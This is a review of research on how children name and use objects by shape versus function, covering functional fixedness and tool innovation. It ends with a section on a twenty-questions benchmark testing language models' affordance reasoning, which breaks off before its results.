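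*Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* combined 71 studies and found a robust shape bias, defined as following shape over features such as color or texture. Because of that definition, the result doesn't tell us whether children also favor shape over function. An earlier version of the paper also notes that most of the research is on English-speaking children.

### Jellybeans from the wrong machine

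In the 1970s, Eve Clark argued that children's first word meanings are about how things look, and Katherine Nelson argued that they are about what things do. This was hard to test with real objects, because objects with the same function tend to look alike. For this reason, Gentner (1978) built two toys for *A Study of Early Word Meaning Using Artificial Objects*. The "jiggy" was a blue and yellow box with an orange face, whose eyes and nose moved when a child worked a lever. The "zimbo" was a converted gumball machine that had a similar lever and gave out jellybeans.

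Children played with both toys, the jiggy and the zimbo, and learned their names. Then Gentner showed them a third machine, which looked almost exactly like the jiggy but produced jellybeans. Most children were astonished. When Gentner asked what it was, children aged two and a half to five mostly called it a jiggy, even though they had asked for the zimbo again and again and had learned its name much faster. Gentner concluded that an object's function influences which names children learn first, while its appearance determines what else they apply the name to.

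The study had 57 participants, some of them adults. Children in the middle of the age range mostly named the hybrid by its function, but older participants mostly went by shape again. Each person judged only one hybrid. "Jiggy" was also a reasonable answer, since somebody could have filled a jiggy with jellybeans.

Smith, Jones and Landau (1996), in *Naming in young children*, make a stronger case for shape because they checked whether children had understood the functions. They made each object by attaching smaller parts to a large base. The "amlas", for example, was a white cork board with red and yellow gears. The test objects included the same gears on a different base and the same board with different parts. They asked some participants whether each test object was an amlas and others whether it was like the first one.

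In two of their four experiments, the researchers also demonstrated a function that needed either the base or the parts. Adults took the function into account both when they judged whether objects were alike and when they decided which objects had the same name. Three-year-olds took it into account when they judged likeness, so they had evidently understood it, but it made no difference to their naming. Their naming did change with how noticeable the bases were compared with the parts.

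Smith and colleagues explain this with what they call "dumb" attention. Children repeatedly hear "This is a ..." while looking at things of a certain shape, until the phrase draws their attention to shape. The researchers compare this to how adults can't help reading a printed word when trying to name the color of its ink. On this account, a child doesn't have to think about what kind of thing an amlas is. Landau, Smith and Jones also found in 1998 that young children extended names by shape. According to Truxaw and colleagues, researchers on this side of the dispute think that function becomes central to names only later, perhaps at about age six.

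### Functions that explain the shape

Kemler Nelson and colleagues object that the functions of many of the invented objects didn't explain their structure, as a real object's function usually does. A sieve has holes because it has to let water through, and a screwdriver has a thin blade because it has to fit a slot. But giving out jellybeans doesn't explain why a box has a face with moving eyes. A child who sees no connection between what a thing does and how it is built may well decide that its makers intended it for something else.

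Kemler Nelson, Russell and colleagues (2000), in *Two-Year-Olds Will Name Artifacts By Their Functions*, made objects whose functions followed simply from structures a child could see. In three experiments, 112 two-year-olds learned names for these objects and then extended the names to new objects according to function, although they had little time with the objects. In the second experiment, they did so even when they had to discover the functions themselves. In the third, all the test objects had some function, so the children couldn't succeed just by choosing the one that did something.

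If two-year-olds can do this, age alone can't explain why the three-year-olds in the 1996 study ignored function. A companion study with four-year-olds, *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts* (Kemler Nelson, Frankenfield and colleagues, 2000), tested more directly whether children rely on function more when it gives a plausible reason for the object's structure. They did, and they also extended names by function more often when they answered slowly, which doesn't fit well with the idea that naming depends on automatic attention.

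In the same study, four-year-olds used function more when they extended names than when they judged similarity, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues found with three-year-olds in 1996. Younger children showed no difference between the two tasks. Smith and colleagues' result may therefore depend on the objects they used.

How children are shown an object's function also matters. Deák, Ray and Pick (2002), in *Matching and Naming Objects by Shape or Function*, point out that many studies used pictures or objects that nobody operated, so children could see the shape but had to remember or infer the function. In their first experiment, an experimenter demonstrated what real objects do. Then 96 three- and four-year-olds put each hybrid object, such as a penlight, in a box with either an object of the same shape (a pen) or one with the same function (a flashlight).

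When the experimenter gave no rule, children matched by function 35 percent of the time. This rose to 64 percent if the experimenter had first told them, on two practice sets, to match things that work the same way. After practice in matching by shape, it was 15 percent. The four-year-olds readily followed whichever rule they were given, but the three-year-olds followed the shape rule and never consistently followed the function rule, even with reminders in a later experiment. Four-year-olds without a rule also tended to match by shape unless they saw the functions while they were matching.

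When Deák and colleagues asked children to name the same objects in their own words, the answers showed that preschoolers were learning to name things by function, though the matching results alone might suggest that function means little to three-year-olds. Three-year-olds may know that a penlight is a kind of light and still find it hard to keep "works the same" in mind as a rule for sorting. This is a good reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from any single version of the task.

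Other evidence suggests that young children pay attention to whether an object would work. In *The role of the structure of parts and of the overall object* (2006), children extended new names to objects that could serve the same function but not to ones that couldn't, although they stayed closer to the original's appearance than adults did.

#### Does knowing the function help children learn the name?

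Gentner had noticed that children learned "zimbo" faster than "jiggy", but the zimbo dispensed jellybeans, which might make any word memorable. In a 2008 study, Kemler Nelson and colleagues tested the effect of function with less exciting objects. They taught 32 four-year-olds names for four objects, including a strap wrench and a cherry pitter. Half the children saw and tried out what each object was for. The other half heard an irrelevant fact about each object, such as that it came in a red box, and fitted the object onto a cutout of its base, which drew their attention to its shape.

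After a short story, the children who knew the functions produced an average of 1.44 of the four names, compared with 0.69 for the others. When they only had to point to the object the experimenter named, both groups did well and did not differ significantly. Six of the 16 children who had not learned the functions asked about them, with questions like "What is this for?", or guessed.

This shows that children care about function and that function helps them remember names. It doesn't settle the dispute about how they extend names, because Gentner had already accepted that function affects which names children learn.

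### Made for dusting, or able to dust

Children may extend names by shape because they care about function. Few objects share a complicated shape by accident, so shape is a good clue to an object's intended use. If that is why children rely on shape, they should stop relying on it when they have a better clue to that use.

In the first study of *Children's reliance on creator's intent in extending names for artifacts*, Diesendruck, Markson and Bloom (2003) gave three-year-olds a reason why two objects had the same shape even though their makers intended them to be different kinds of thing. For example, one object might be a container for the other. With this explanation, the children's shape bias disappeared. This fits the idea that children treat shape as a clue to what the maker intended, but an explanation that presents the objects as different kinds comes close to telling children the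 answer.

The second study used sets of three objects. Some children heard only the name of the first object, some also heard what it could do, and some heard what all three objects were made to do. Only the last group extended the name by function instead of shape. Diesendruck and colleagues concluded that children's shape bias comes from their intuitions about what objects are intended to be.

Truxaw and colleagues noticed that only the children who heard what the objects were made for had the matches and mismatches pointed out to them. To separate the effects of wording and comparison, the researchers varied them independently. They told some children that the felt "can dust", others that the experimenter uses it for dusting, and others that it "was made for dusting". These descriptions roughly correspond to an affordance, a use and a design function. The experimenter also told and showed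 some of the children how each of the other two objects was like or unlike the first in shape and function.

The table shows how many times out of four the 154 children, mostly three- and four-year-olds, chose the object with the same shape. Guessing would give an average of 2.

| | Name only | "Can do" | "Used for" | "Made for" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the comparison | 3.27 | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.52 |
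| With the comparison | – | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.59 |

Children chose by function about 18 percent of the time when they heard only a name, 34 percent when they also heard what the named object does, and 60 percent when they also heard a comparison pointing out the matches and mismatches. The wording made no significant difference. So the comparison probably produced the switch in the 2003 study.

Even with the comparison, the preference for function was modest. The average across the three groups was 1.61 shape choices (standard error about 0.18), only about two standard errors below the number expected from guessing.

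The results show that children can extend a name by function without hearing what the object's maker intended, but children may still care what it was made for. The experimenter acted out the dusting in every version, and a child who sees an adult dust with an odd piece of felt may assume that it is for dusting. Truxaw and colleagues give the example of a vacuum cleaner, which can scare the cat although nobody would call that its function. A test that used side effects like this would separate what an object can do from what it was made for much better.

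The full script, with its comparison, seems to produce similar results elsewhere. *Are Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Initially Attuned to Object Function* (Field, Allen and Lewis, 2015) repeated it in England with 45 typically developing children aged two to seven. They chose by function 66 percent of the time, and 53 percent of them did so on at least three of the four trials, compared with the 31 percent (5/16) expected from guessing. The children with better language skills were more likely to choose by function. But 29 percent chose by shape on at least three trials, even though the experimenter had just told them that the object with the same shape couldn't do the job.

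The studies therefore disagree largely because they give children different amounts of help. Children tend to extend a name by shape when the object's function is hidden, is unrelated to its structure, or has to be remembered. They are more likely to extend it by function when they can see why the object works, have time to think, or hear somebody compare the choices.

### Teaching infants what a kiv is

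There are two possible reasons why children need this help. Function may be too hard a concept for them, since it involves a person, an action, a tool and often a second object, and unfolds over time. Or it may only be harder to see, because children can see an object's shape whenever they look at it, but its function only when somebody uses it. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, reasoned that if function were too hard, nobody could teach infants to name things by it.

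The study included 24 infants, all 17 months old at the start, and half were randomly assigned to training. Once a week for seven weeks, these 12 infants played with an experimenter for 12 minutes and learned four made-up names for objects. A "kiv" cuts Play-Doh, a "dax" picks up flowers with a magnet, a "pisk" makes a noise when someone shakes it, and a "zav" presses a pattern into Play-Doh.

For each name, the infants saw two objects that had the same function but different shapes and colors. For example, the experimenter called each of two objects a "kiv" and showed that it could cut Play-Doh. Halfway through, she brought out a contrast object with the shape of one kiv and the color of the other. She tried to cut with it, failed, and said that it was not a kiv because it couldn't cut Play-Doh. A child who thought that "kiv" meant a certain shape or color would have expected this object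 to be a kiv, so the failure was evidence against both ideas. Each name and function came up at least ten times in a session.

The other 12 infants played with the same objects and the same Play-Doh for just as long, but the experimenter never named the objects or showed what they did.

In the eighth week, both groups took a test with the training objects. The experimenter held up a kiv, named it, explained what it was for and cut Play-Doh with it. She then offered three other objects, one matching the kiv in function, one in shape and one in color, and silently showed whether each could cut. Then she asked for the other kiv. In the ninth week, the infants took the same test with new objects, names and functions. Each test had eight trials, and an infant who guessed would pick the function match a third of the time.

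| Function choices (%) | Trained infants | Other infants | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 8, familiar names | 57.4 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| Week 9, new names | 57.7 | 40.0 | 33.3 |

In both tests, the trained infants chose by function significantly more often than the other infants and more often than chance, while the other infants did not differ significantly from chance. The second test matters more because it used names and functions that no infant had met, whereas a child could pass the first by remembering what "kiv" means. The trained infants must have learned something more general, such as that things with the same name have the same function.

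That makes it hard to argue that children of this age can't use function to extend names. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues conclude that shape comes first because it is easier to see, but they inferred this by ruling out the alternative and didn't vary how visible the functions were. The untrained infants saw every function demonstrated during the tests and still didn't reliably use it, so seeing a function for a few seconds isn't enough. If visibility is the explanation, its effect probably builds up over months, as children learn many names for things whose shapes they can always see and whose functions they see only occasionally.

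The training may also have taught the infants what this experimenter wanted. For seven weeks they had heard her reject objects that failed at a job, while the other group had heard no names at all. A third group that learned names for things of the same color, say, would have shown how much of the effect came from practice with naming games. But infants don't seem to learn just any rule this way. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues mention that an earlier attempt to teach 15- to 20-month-olds to name objects by material failed, even though the training was very similar. They suspect that infants pick up a rule only if their everyday experience supports it.

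In earlier research, infants of the same age who were taught to name things by shape also learned more nouns outside the laboratory. Function training had no clear effect of this kind. Parents reported that the trained infants' vocabularies grew from an average of 56 words to 136, and the other infants' from 45 to 104, but the difference in growth was not significant. With 12 infants in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

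Both sides' accounts of how children learn names fit this result. Infants may have reasoned about what kind of thing a kiv is, or they may have learned by association that names go with functions. If they learned by association, then "dumb" learning can pick out a property as complicated as function, provided the examples include objects that look right but don't work.

### Eating a toothbrush

An experimenter controls everything a child knows about an invented object, but children learn about familiar objects from daily life, and some of these objects have many more uses than others. In *Object Functions and Words Reexamined* (Weaver and Saffran, 2025), 40 toddlers of about two years old watched pairs of short videos at home. In each pair, one video showed someone using an object in its usual way, and the other showed the same object used in an odd way. Each odd use was the usual use of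 another object, so the person ate the toothbrush and brushed her teeth with the apple. Toddlers tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so those who know the usual use should look longer at the odd one.

| Object | Usual use | Odd use | Time spent looking at the odd use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | brushing teeth | eating | 70.9 |
| Crayon | drawing | bouncing | 60.9 |
| Apple | eating | brushing teeth | 47.7 |
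| Ball | bouncing | drawing | 42.4 |

Only the results for the toothbrush and the crayon were significantly above 50 percent, the level expected if toddlers had no preference. The crayon result is doubtful because toddlers liked watching things bounce. They watched the bouncing about 61 percent of the time when the object was a crayon and 58 percent when it was a ball, which is not a significant difference. The toothbrush result is firmer because toddlers watched someone eat about 52 percent of the time when the object was an apple and 71 percent when it was a toothbrush.

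Weaver and Saffran suggest that toddlers have stronger expectations about objects with one main use. A toothbrush is nearly always for brushing teeth, but people throw, kick, roll and bounce balls. To check this, they counted verbs in recordings of parents talking to young children. "Toothbrush" and "crayon" occurred with fewer different verbs than "apple" and "ball" did, so a simple record of co-occurrence contains information about how many ways people use a thing. But the comparison covers only four nouns, and it doesn't show whether toddlers learned about toothbrushes from what they heard or from having their teeth brushed.

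Toddlers who could say more words looked longer at the odd uses, and vocabulary size explained 13.8 percent of the variation. This may be because children who talk more can ask for things and hear more about them, or because some other ability helps with both talking and recognizing odd uses. How well the toddlers recognized the names of these four objects did not predict their reactions to the odd uses. Most of them knew the names, so their scores may have varied too little to reveal a link. It may also be that a child can know what a toothbrush is called without having firm expectations about what people do with it.

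Weaver and Saffran also think that part of the long disagreement arises because researchers mean different things by "function". Some mean what the maker intended, some mean what people usually do with an object, and others mean what its structure allows. Weaver and Saffran's videos mostly test conventional use and do not control for whether an object's structure would allow the odd use. Eating a toothbrush is both unusual and unworkable, so toddlers could be surprised for either reason. A better comparison would show someone scrubbing a muddy shoe with a toothbrush and someone trying to eat soup with one. Both uses are unusual, but only the first would work. If toddlers were more surprised by the soup, that would suggest they know something about bristles as well as about what people normally do.

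## How children learn what an object is for

A toddler could learn what a toothbrush is for by handling one, looking at its bristles and handle, or watching other people use it. In daily life, these sources nearly always indicate the same use, because people shape objects to suit a purpose and then use them for it. To find out what each source contributes, researchers have to separate them, for example by giving children two tools that work equally well and showing them a use for only one.

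### Learning by moving and handling

Infants learn what their bodies can do on different surfaces largely by moving around on them. In the 1990s, the psychologist Karen Adolph encouraged infants to go down a walkway with an adjustable slope, while an experimenter stood by to catch them. Infants who had just learned to crawl plunged headfirst down slopes far too steep for them. After some weeks of crawling, they judged quite accurately which slopes they could manage. When they learned to walk, they walked straight over the edge of slopes they had avoided as crawlers.

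So the infants had learned what they could do on a slope while crawling, and had to learn it again for walking, rather than simply learning that steep slopes are dangerous. This fits Gibson's claim that an affordance is relative to a body.

Handling things can also make infants less flexible. In a 2007 study by Barrett, Davis and Needham, summarized in a Macmillan textbook, infants of 12 and 18 months used an unfamiliar tool to turn on a light but failed to use a spoon in the new way the task required. They had presumably held spoons at many meals, so a familiar movement may have held them back, rather than any idea of what spoons are for. *How children come to (not) detect and apply multiple functions for objects* (2024) similarly proposes that children who use an object form one representation centered on the action and a higher-level one centered on the purpose.

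Children seem to remember the action they see with a new object better than the object's function or name. In *Preschoolers fast map and retain artifact functions as efficiently as artifact names*, Holland, Hyde and colleagues (2018) showed three-year-olds a new object once, with an action, a function and a name. The children remembered the action at a rate better than chance, but not the function or the name.

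### Two tools that work equally well

Casler and Kelemen (2005), in *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, tested whether children learn what a tool is for from seeing someone use it on purpose. They showed 18 four-year-olds, 18 five-year-olds and 16 undergraduates two unfamiliar tools that looked different. An experimenter used one to launch a small foam toy out of a tube. The other came wrapped in birthday paper. Participants heard interesting facts about it and slotted it into a similar tube, so that they handled it too. They spent only about a minute on each tool.

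The experimenter then held out both tools and asked which one they would need to launch a toy or to crush a cracker. Either tool could do either job. In some trials, the demonstrated tool was harder to get or less familiar than the other one. For example, it was out of easy reach or in a tightly closed container. These are the percentages of trials in which participants chose the demonstrated tool:

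| | Launching a toy | Launching a toy, other tool handier | Crushing a cracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 76 | 80 | 50 |
| Five-year-olds | 76 | 76 | 47 |
| Adults | 90 | 85 | 13 |

Children and adults evidently went back to the tool they had seen somebody use for the job, even when the other was easier to get. The tools' structure can't explain this preference, because both would have launched the toy. Liking what is familiar doesn't explain it either, since 33 of the 36 children preferred a new toy to a familiar one in a separate task.

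The cracker results are less clear. Adults avoided using the demonstrated tool to crush crackers, as if it were only for launching toys. The children chose each tool about equally often, so there is no sign that they thought of the demonstrated tool as only for launching. Casler and Kelemen suspected that asking the same questions repeatedly had made the children change their answers.

In a second study, they therefore split the questions between two sessions, one to three days apart, so that children answered fewer at a time. It included 16 two-year-olds with an average age of 31 months, 16 three-year-olds and 16 four-year-olds. This time the demonstrated tool turned on a light, and the experimenter held the tools end to end to show that the parts that went into the slot were the same size. Again, the figures are percentages of choices of the demonstrated tool:

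| | Light, first day | Light, days later | Cracker, first day | Cracker, days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year-olds | 78 | 75 | 38 | 25 |
| Three-year-olds | 88 | 84 | 38 | 31 |
| Four-year-olds | 84 | 88 | 25 | 22 |

At every age, children chose the demonstrated tool much more often for the light than for the cracker, and the difference was still there days later. Some of the cracker figures, including the three-year-olds', are not reliably below 50 percent. Children also said that their teacher, who had not been there, would need the same tool for each job as they did. When it was their turn to color, 88 percent of the two-year-olds picked the crayon that the experimenter had not used, so the children weren't just copying her.

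#### Monkeys and younger toddlers

Casler and Kelemen contrast these children with captive capuchin and tamarin monkeys. The monkeys are sensitive to the physical features that make a tool work. But even after long training in pulling food toward themselves with one tool, they don't prefer it to another that would work. In this report's terms, the monkeys notice what a tool affords but don't seem to treat it as being for anything. The contrast is only suggestive, because it compares separate experiments and the monkey experiments were designed to answer other questions.

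Slightly younger children behave differently from both. In a later experiment, described in *Reasoning about artifacts at 24 months*, Casler and Kelemen (2007) showed 24 toddlers a tool ringing a bell. The toddlers chose that tool 75 percent of the time to ring the bell again, but also 71 percent of the time to crush dried pasta. It made no difference whether the same experimenter or a new one tested them on the second visit.

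Casler and Kelemen conclude that these toddlers already expect objects to have functions but don't yet reserve each tool for one job. The first conclusion seems less certain, because a toddler who thought of the demonstrated tool as the one that works would make the same choices. The avoidance seen in older children is better evidence that they think a tool has a job of its own.

Even that avoidance could come from children reasoning that an adult who asks for something new must want them to use the other tool, much as they assume that a new word refers to the object they can't yet name. But children younger than 24 months already use this kind of reasoning to learn words, and the toddlers in the 2007 study did not apply it to tools.

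#### Watching from another room

Children can also learn a tool's function without handling it or being taught. In *Learning About Tool Categories via Eavesdropping*, Phillips, Seston and Kelemen let three-year-olds watch on a monitor while an adult in another room used one of two tools to ring a bell. After watching for less than 40 seconds, the children preferred that kind of tool for the bell and avoided it for another task, and they still did so on a second day. Two-year-olds did much the same when they watched through a window and the tools were easier to tell apart.

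Children also pay attention to an object's structure. Kemler Nelson and colleagues found that two-year-olds name things by function when they can see how the structure makes the function possible. Phillips and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which two- and four-year-olds tended to choose the better of two tools even when an adult gave incidental signs of preferring the worse one. But in an experiment that the same researchers reported in 2004, an adult picked up a good tool, acted as if this was a mistake and deliberately exchanged it for a poor one. Many two- and three-year-olds then chose the poor tool. Children may rely more on other people who seem to know exactly what they are doing.

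### What the maker intended

A demonstration shows what somebody uses a tool for, but not what its maker intended. Most adults would say that a coin is still for spending even if someone has used it as a screwdriver for years. Psychologists say that people who judge what an object is for by its maker's intention are taking the *design stance*, a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. But *Artifacts and Original Intent* (Barrett, Laurence and Margolis, 2008) points out that Dennett himself did not think the maker's intention settles what an object is for, and wrote that the inventor is "just another user".

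Psychologists test for the design stance with stories in which someone makes an object for one purpose and someone else uses it for another. In one story, an object made to trap bugs is later used to collect raindrops. *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (German and Defeyter, 2000) summarizes two sets of results. In one, four-year-olds chose the original purpose as the true one 61 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for adults. In the other, five-year-olds chose the original and new purposes equally often. Researchers therefore disagree about when the design stance appears, with estimates from about age four to about six or seven.

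Defeyter and German (2003), in *Acquiring an understanding of design*, suggest two reasons why children might come to understand design late. Children constantly see people use things but rarely see anyone design them. Design is also a complicated idea because it involves one person's intentions about what another person will want to do. A child who can't distinguish the maker's intention from the user's may think "made for trapping bugs" only means that somebody traps bugs with the object.

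Even adults don't take the design stance consistently. Barrett and colleagues told stories to 108 British students and 24 Shuar adults. The Shuar live by hunting and gardening in the Amazon region of Ecuador and make many of their own belongings. In one story, a man makes an object out of string to catch fish. The river carries it away, and another man finds it and hangs it between two trees to rest in. The researchers then asked participants whether the object was a fishing net or a hammock.

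The Shuar chose the original category 73.6 percent of the time and the students 62.0 percent, not a significant difference. The answers hardly changed when participants were told that everyone in the second man's village rests in such things. But the students chose the original category only 51 percent of the time when the question mentioned it second. About 44 percent of all participants chose it in half their stories or fewer. The researchers suggest that some people may not think in terms of design at all, and that the forced choice may exaggerate a weak tendency.

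### When the usual use gets in the way

Knowing what an object is for can make people slower to notice its other uses. The psychologist Karl Duncker demonstrated this effect, called functional fixedness, by giving people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks and asking them to fix the candle to a vertical surface so that it could burn. The best solution is to use the tack box as a platform. People were less likely to think of this, and took longer, when the box was full of tacks than when the tacks were beside it.

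German and Defeyter turned this into a task for children aged five to seven. Bobo the bear can't reach a toy on a high shelf, and a tower of his building blocks is too short. The solution is to turn a wooden box upside down and build the tower on top of it. Half of the 60 children first saw the box holding the blocks and other objects, and the other half saw it empty, with the objects next to it. The times are averages for the children who used the box:

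| | Solved, full box (%) | Solved, empty box (%) | Seconds, full box | Seconds, empty box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds | 60 | 80 | 44.5 | 55.8 |
| Six-year-olds | 60 | 90 | 113.8 | 50.7 |
| Seven-year-olds | 40 | 89 | 115.3 | 28.9 |

Seeing the box used as a container slowed the six- and seven-year-olds a great deal but did not slow the five-year-olds. Each group had only ten children, and only four of the seven-year-olds who saw the full box used it, so their average time is based on very little data. But German and Defeyter also report later tests with 100 children. Among the five-year-olds, 64 percent solved the problem with the full box and 65 percent with the empty one. Among the seven-year-olds, the figures were 18 and 89 percent.

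#### New tools, new functions

The older children may have been slower because they had spent more years putting things into boxes. Defeyter and German tested this in 2003 with tools that no child had seen before. A toy pet was stuck in a clear tube, and only a long stick was both narrow enough and long enough to push it out. Some of the 120 children first saw what the stick was used for. It either lit up a cup or made a sound when someone pushed it into a box. The rest saw the same objects without a demonstration. The table shows how many children picked the right stick first:

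| | After a demonstration (%) | No demonstration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds | 75 | 75 |
| Six-year-olds | 35 | 95 |
| Seven-year-olds | 40 | 80 |

All the children had equally little experience with the sticks, and all could say what the sticks were for, so neither long habit nor better knowledge of the function explains why only the older ones had trouble. Defeyter and German argue that at about six, children begin to organize what they know about an object around what it was designed for, so reminding them of its function makes other uses harder to think of. On their account, younger children treat that function as just one of the things a person might do with the object.

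Another test with familiar objects had a similar result. Defeyter and German asked five- and seven-year-olds for as many uses of a brick as possible, and both groups tended to begin with building. Seven-year-olds then gave variations on building, such as making a wall, a school or a castle, while five-year-olds were more likely to suggest something different, such as stopping a door from blowing shut.

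But the stick experiment doesn't show that design in particular causes the difficulty. The experimenter said that a puppet "uses" the sticks to make light or music, and didn't say why anyone had made them. The children may have inferred that the sticks were made for that purpose, or just seeing the use may have been enough to cause the difficulty. Defeyter and German also acknowledge that Kelemen found no correlation between children's understanding of design and their functional fixedness.

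The five-year-olds' flexibility can be consistent with Casler and Kelemen's finding that two-year-olds keep a tool for its job. In that study, another tool always worked just as well, so children could avoid the demonstrated one and still do the task. In the tube task, only the demonstrated stick would work. A child could prefer to keep a tool for its usual job and still use it for something else when no other tool would work.

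#### A failed replication

A 2025 study by Lamothe, Perez and Schulz, *Functional fixedness and cooties*, casts some doubt on the age difference. They gave 112 children aged five to eight a version of the tube task in which the stick had a magnet on its end. In the demonstration, an adult used the magnet to brush iron filings off a picture. Children solved the problem in an average of about 6 seconds without the demonstration and 32 seconds after it. The demonstration affected the five-year-olds as much as the older children.

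Each condition had only about 27 children, spread over four years of age, so the study could easily have missed an age difference. The task also gave children a good reason to try the magnet, because the experimenter told them that a "metal ball" was stuck in the tube, although the ball was not magnetic. After the adult's demonstration, 26 percent of the children swept the stick along the outside of the tube, compared with 4 percent of those who saw no demonstration. Some of the delay may therefore have been sensible problem solving. Still, the study makes it less certain that five-year-olds are immune to functional fixedness.

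Lamothe and colleagues also found that it matters who uses the tool. Children took 49 seconds on average after seeing a group of children of their own gender use the magnet, and 17 seconds after seeing children of a different gender use it. If functional fixedness depended only on knowing the stick's function, the two groups should have been about equally slow.

People can be fixed on an object's usual use even if they grow up with few specialized tools. German and Barrett (2005), in *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture*, found this effect, called functional fixedness, among Shuar adolescents with an average age of 16. In one task, described in Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, participants had to help a bear and a rabbit on opposite sides of an imaginary river. A spoon was the only object long enough to reach across, and participants took longer to choose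 it if they had first seen it presented in a way that reflected its normal use.

### Making a hook

Five-year-olds may be less tied to an object's usual use, but a task with a pipe cleaner suggests that they are not natural inventors. A small bucket with a sticker in it sits at the bottom of a narrow upright tube, and the child has a straight pipe cleaner and a piece of string. The solution is to bend the end of the pipe cleaner into a hook and lift out the bucket by its handle.

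Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn't child's play*, found that children aged three to five consistently failed to make a hook, while eight-year-olds did about as well as adults. But when children aged four to seven could choose a ready-made tool, they chose the hook. Children also did well in Yiu and colleagues' tests, where they again only had to choose.

Cutting, Apperly and Beck (2011), in *Why do Children Lack the Flexibility to Innovate Tools?*, added a second task, in which children had to straighten a folded pipe cleaner to push a ball out of a tube. In their larger experiment, these were the numbers of children who succeeded without help:

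| | Made a hook | Straightened the pipe cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Four- and five-year-olds | 3 of 44 | 18 of 44 |
| Six- and seven-year-olds | 20 of 48 | 34 of 48 |

Almost all the children who failed could make the tool once they had seen the experimenter bend or unbend another pipe cleaner. Telling them beforehand that they could "make something" with the materials didn't help, so they probably didn't fail because they thought they had to leave the pipe cleaner unchanged. Many also tried more than one object, which suggests they were not just stuck on their first idea.

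Cutting and colleagues think the task is hard because children know where they start and what their goal is but have to work out the steps in between. *The puzzling difficulty of tool innovation* (2014) adds that older children could combine the parts of the solution but had trouble thinking of them, while younger children could not combine the parts even when the experimenters supplied them.

Researchers borrowed the hook task from work on crows, after a New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a piece of wire into a hook. But Betty, unlike the children, had already seen a hook in that task. University of Birmingham's *Paper explores children’s tool innovation* describes a 2017 study that made the comparison fairer by letting children use a ready-made hook first. This made them significantly more likely to solve the problem, and the researchers concluded that children aged four to seven do at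 least as well as members of the crow family. However, these children had already seen the kind of tool they needed, so they had less to invent themselves.

Functional fixedness doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to making a hook, because it affects older children more, while younger children have the most trouble making one. Designers' intentions don't seem to matter much either, since Cutting (2019) found that telling children aged five to eight what a designer had intended did not affect their tool making. A child can therefore see new uses for a box and still be unable to think of a tool that doesn't exist yet.

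People evidently learn both what an object can do and what it is for, and knowing what it is for narrows the uses they consider. This usually saves time. As Casler and Kelemen point out, someone who wants to write looks for a pen instead of working out which nearby objects could leave a lasting mark on paper. It is a disadvantage when there is no pen, or when the only thing that will reach across the river is a spoon. Defeyter and German mention a woman with semantic dementia who had lost the knowledge of what objects are for. She could no longer say that a jug is for pouring, but she could still say that she put flowers in hers.

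## Whether language models reason from physical properties or from object names

Hodges and colleagues tested two patients with semantic dementia and found that the disease had damaged their recall but largely spared their ability to reason from physical properties. Researchers can try to separate the two abilities in a language model by describing only an object's material and shape, without giving its name.

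To test whether a model reasons from physical properties, researchers have to hide the object's name, because the model can use the name to recall both the object's uses and its properties. If a model answers that a knife can cut, it may have stored "cutting" with "knife", or it may have stored that knives have a thin, hard edge and inferred from this that they can cut. Asking for reasons doesn't help much, because people have often written that knives cut because they are sharp, and a model could recall that explanation too. Asking about unusual uses, as Gjerde and colleagues did, reduces the problem, but GPT-4o could still get a lot of information about the object from the word "wig".

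### A game with a hidden object

Jiang and colleagues removed the object's name by turning the test into a version of Twenty Questions, called *AFFORDANCE20Q*. Players try to guess something the object can do, rather than what the object is.

The player model is given a list of eight affordances, such as "pierce through", "store liquid" and "transmit light". One belongs to a hidden object and the other seven are distractors. The player asks yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size or surface, one property at a time. It may ask whether the object is made of metal, but not whether it is a tool or whether people cut with it. A second model, the Checker, rejects questions that break these rules. A third, the Oracle, is given the object and answers the questions. The player can guess at any point, but only once, and must guess after 20 questions. Random guessing would be right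 12.5 percent of the time.

The 1,009 games cover 454 objects and 59 affordances. The researchers left out objects that work by a hidden mechanism, such as microwave ovens, because no question about shape or material would reveal that they heat food. GPT-4.1 proposed which objects have which affordances, and people checked its proposals. Three other people labeled a sample of 1,298 object-affordance pairs, and their majority verdict matched the official label for 85.2 percent of them. Some games therefore probably have debatable answers, so even a perfect reasoner might not score 100 percent.

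The Oracle, a fairly small open model called Qwen3-14B, also makes mistakes. It agreed with people on 93.4 percent of 300 questions. If its errors are independent, a game with 18 questions has about a 70 percent chance of containing at least one wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5 for six of the players, whose scores changed by at most 2.6 points. But GPT-5 agreed with people on 95.5 percent of the same questions, so the replacement removed only about a third of the errors and doesn't show how the players would do with an Oracle that was always right.

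#### How much a question reveals

To measure how useful each question was, the researchers chose ten representative objects for each affordance. After every answer, they counted how many of these objects still fitted everything the player had heard. If n(a) is the number left for affordance a, its share is b(a) = n(a) / Σ n, where the sum covers all eight affordances. The *information gain* of turn t compares the shares after the answer with those before it:

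IG = Σ b_t(a) × log₂( b_t(a) / b_{t−1}(a) )

At the start, each affordance has ten objects out of 80, so every share is 1/8. Suppose the answer to "Is it made of metal?" rules out all the objects for four affordances and none for the other four. The remaining four shares rise to 1/4, and the other four fall to zero and add nothing. The gain is

4 × 1/4 × log₂( (1/4) / (1/8) ) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

Three questions this good would identify the affordance. If the answer instead rules out half the objects for every affordance, the player learns something about the object but nothing about which affordance to choose. The shares don't change, so the gain is zero.

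The formula measures how much the shares change, and they can change without narrowing the choice. If two affordances have nine and three objects left, and an answer reduces these to one and three, the shares go from 3/4 and 1/4 to 1/4 and 3/4. The player is as uncertain as before, but the formula gives a gain of about 0.79 bits.

### How people and models did

Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models. Five volunteers also played 30 percent of the games. The table shows the share of games that players won and the average number of turns those games took.

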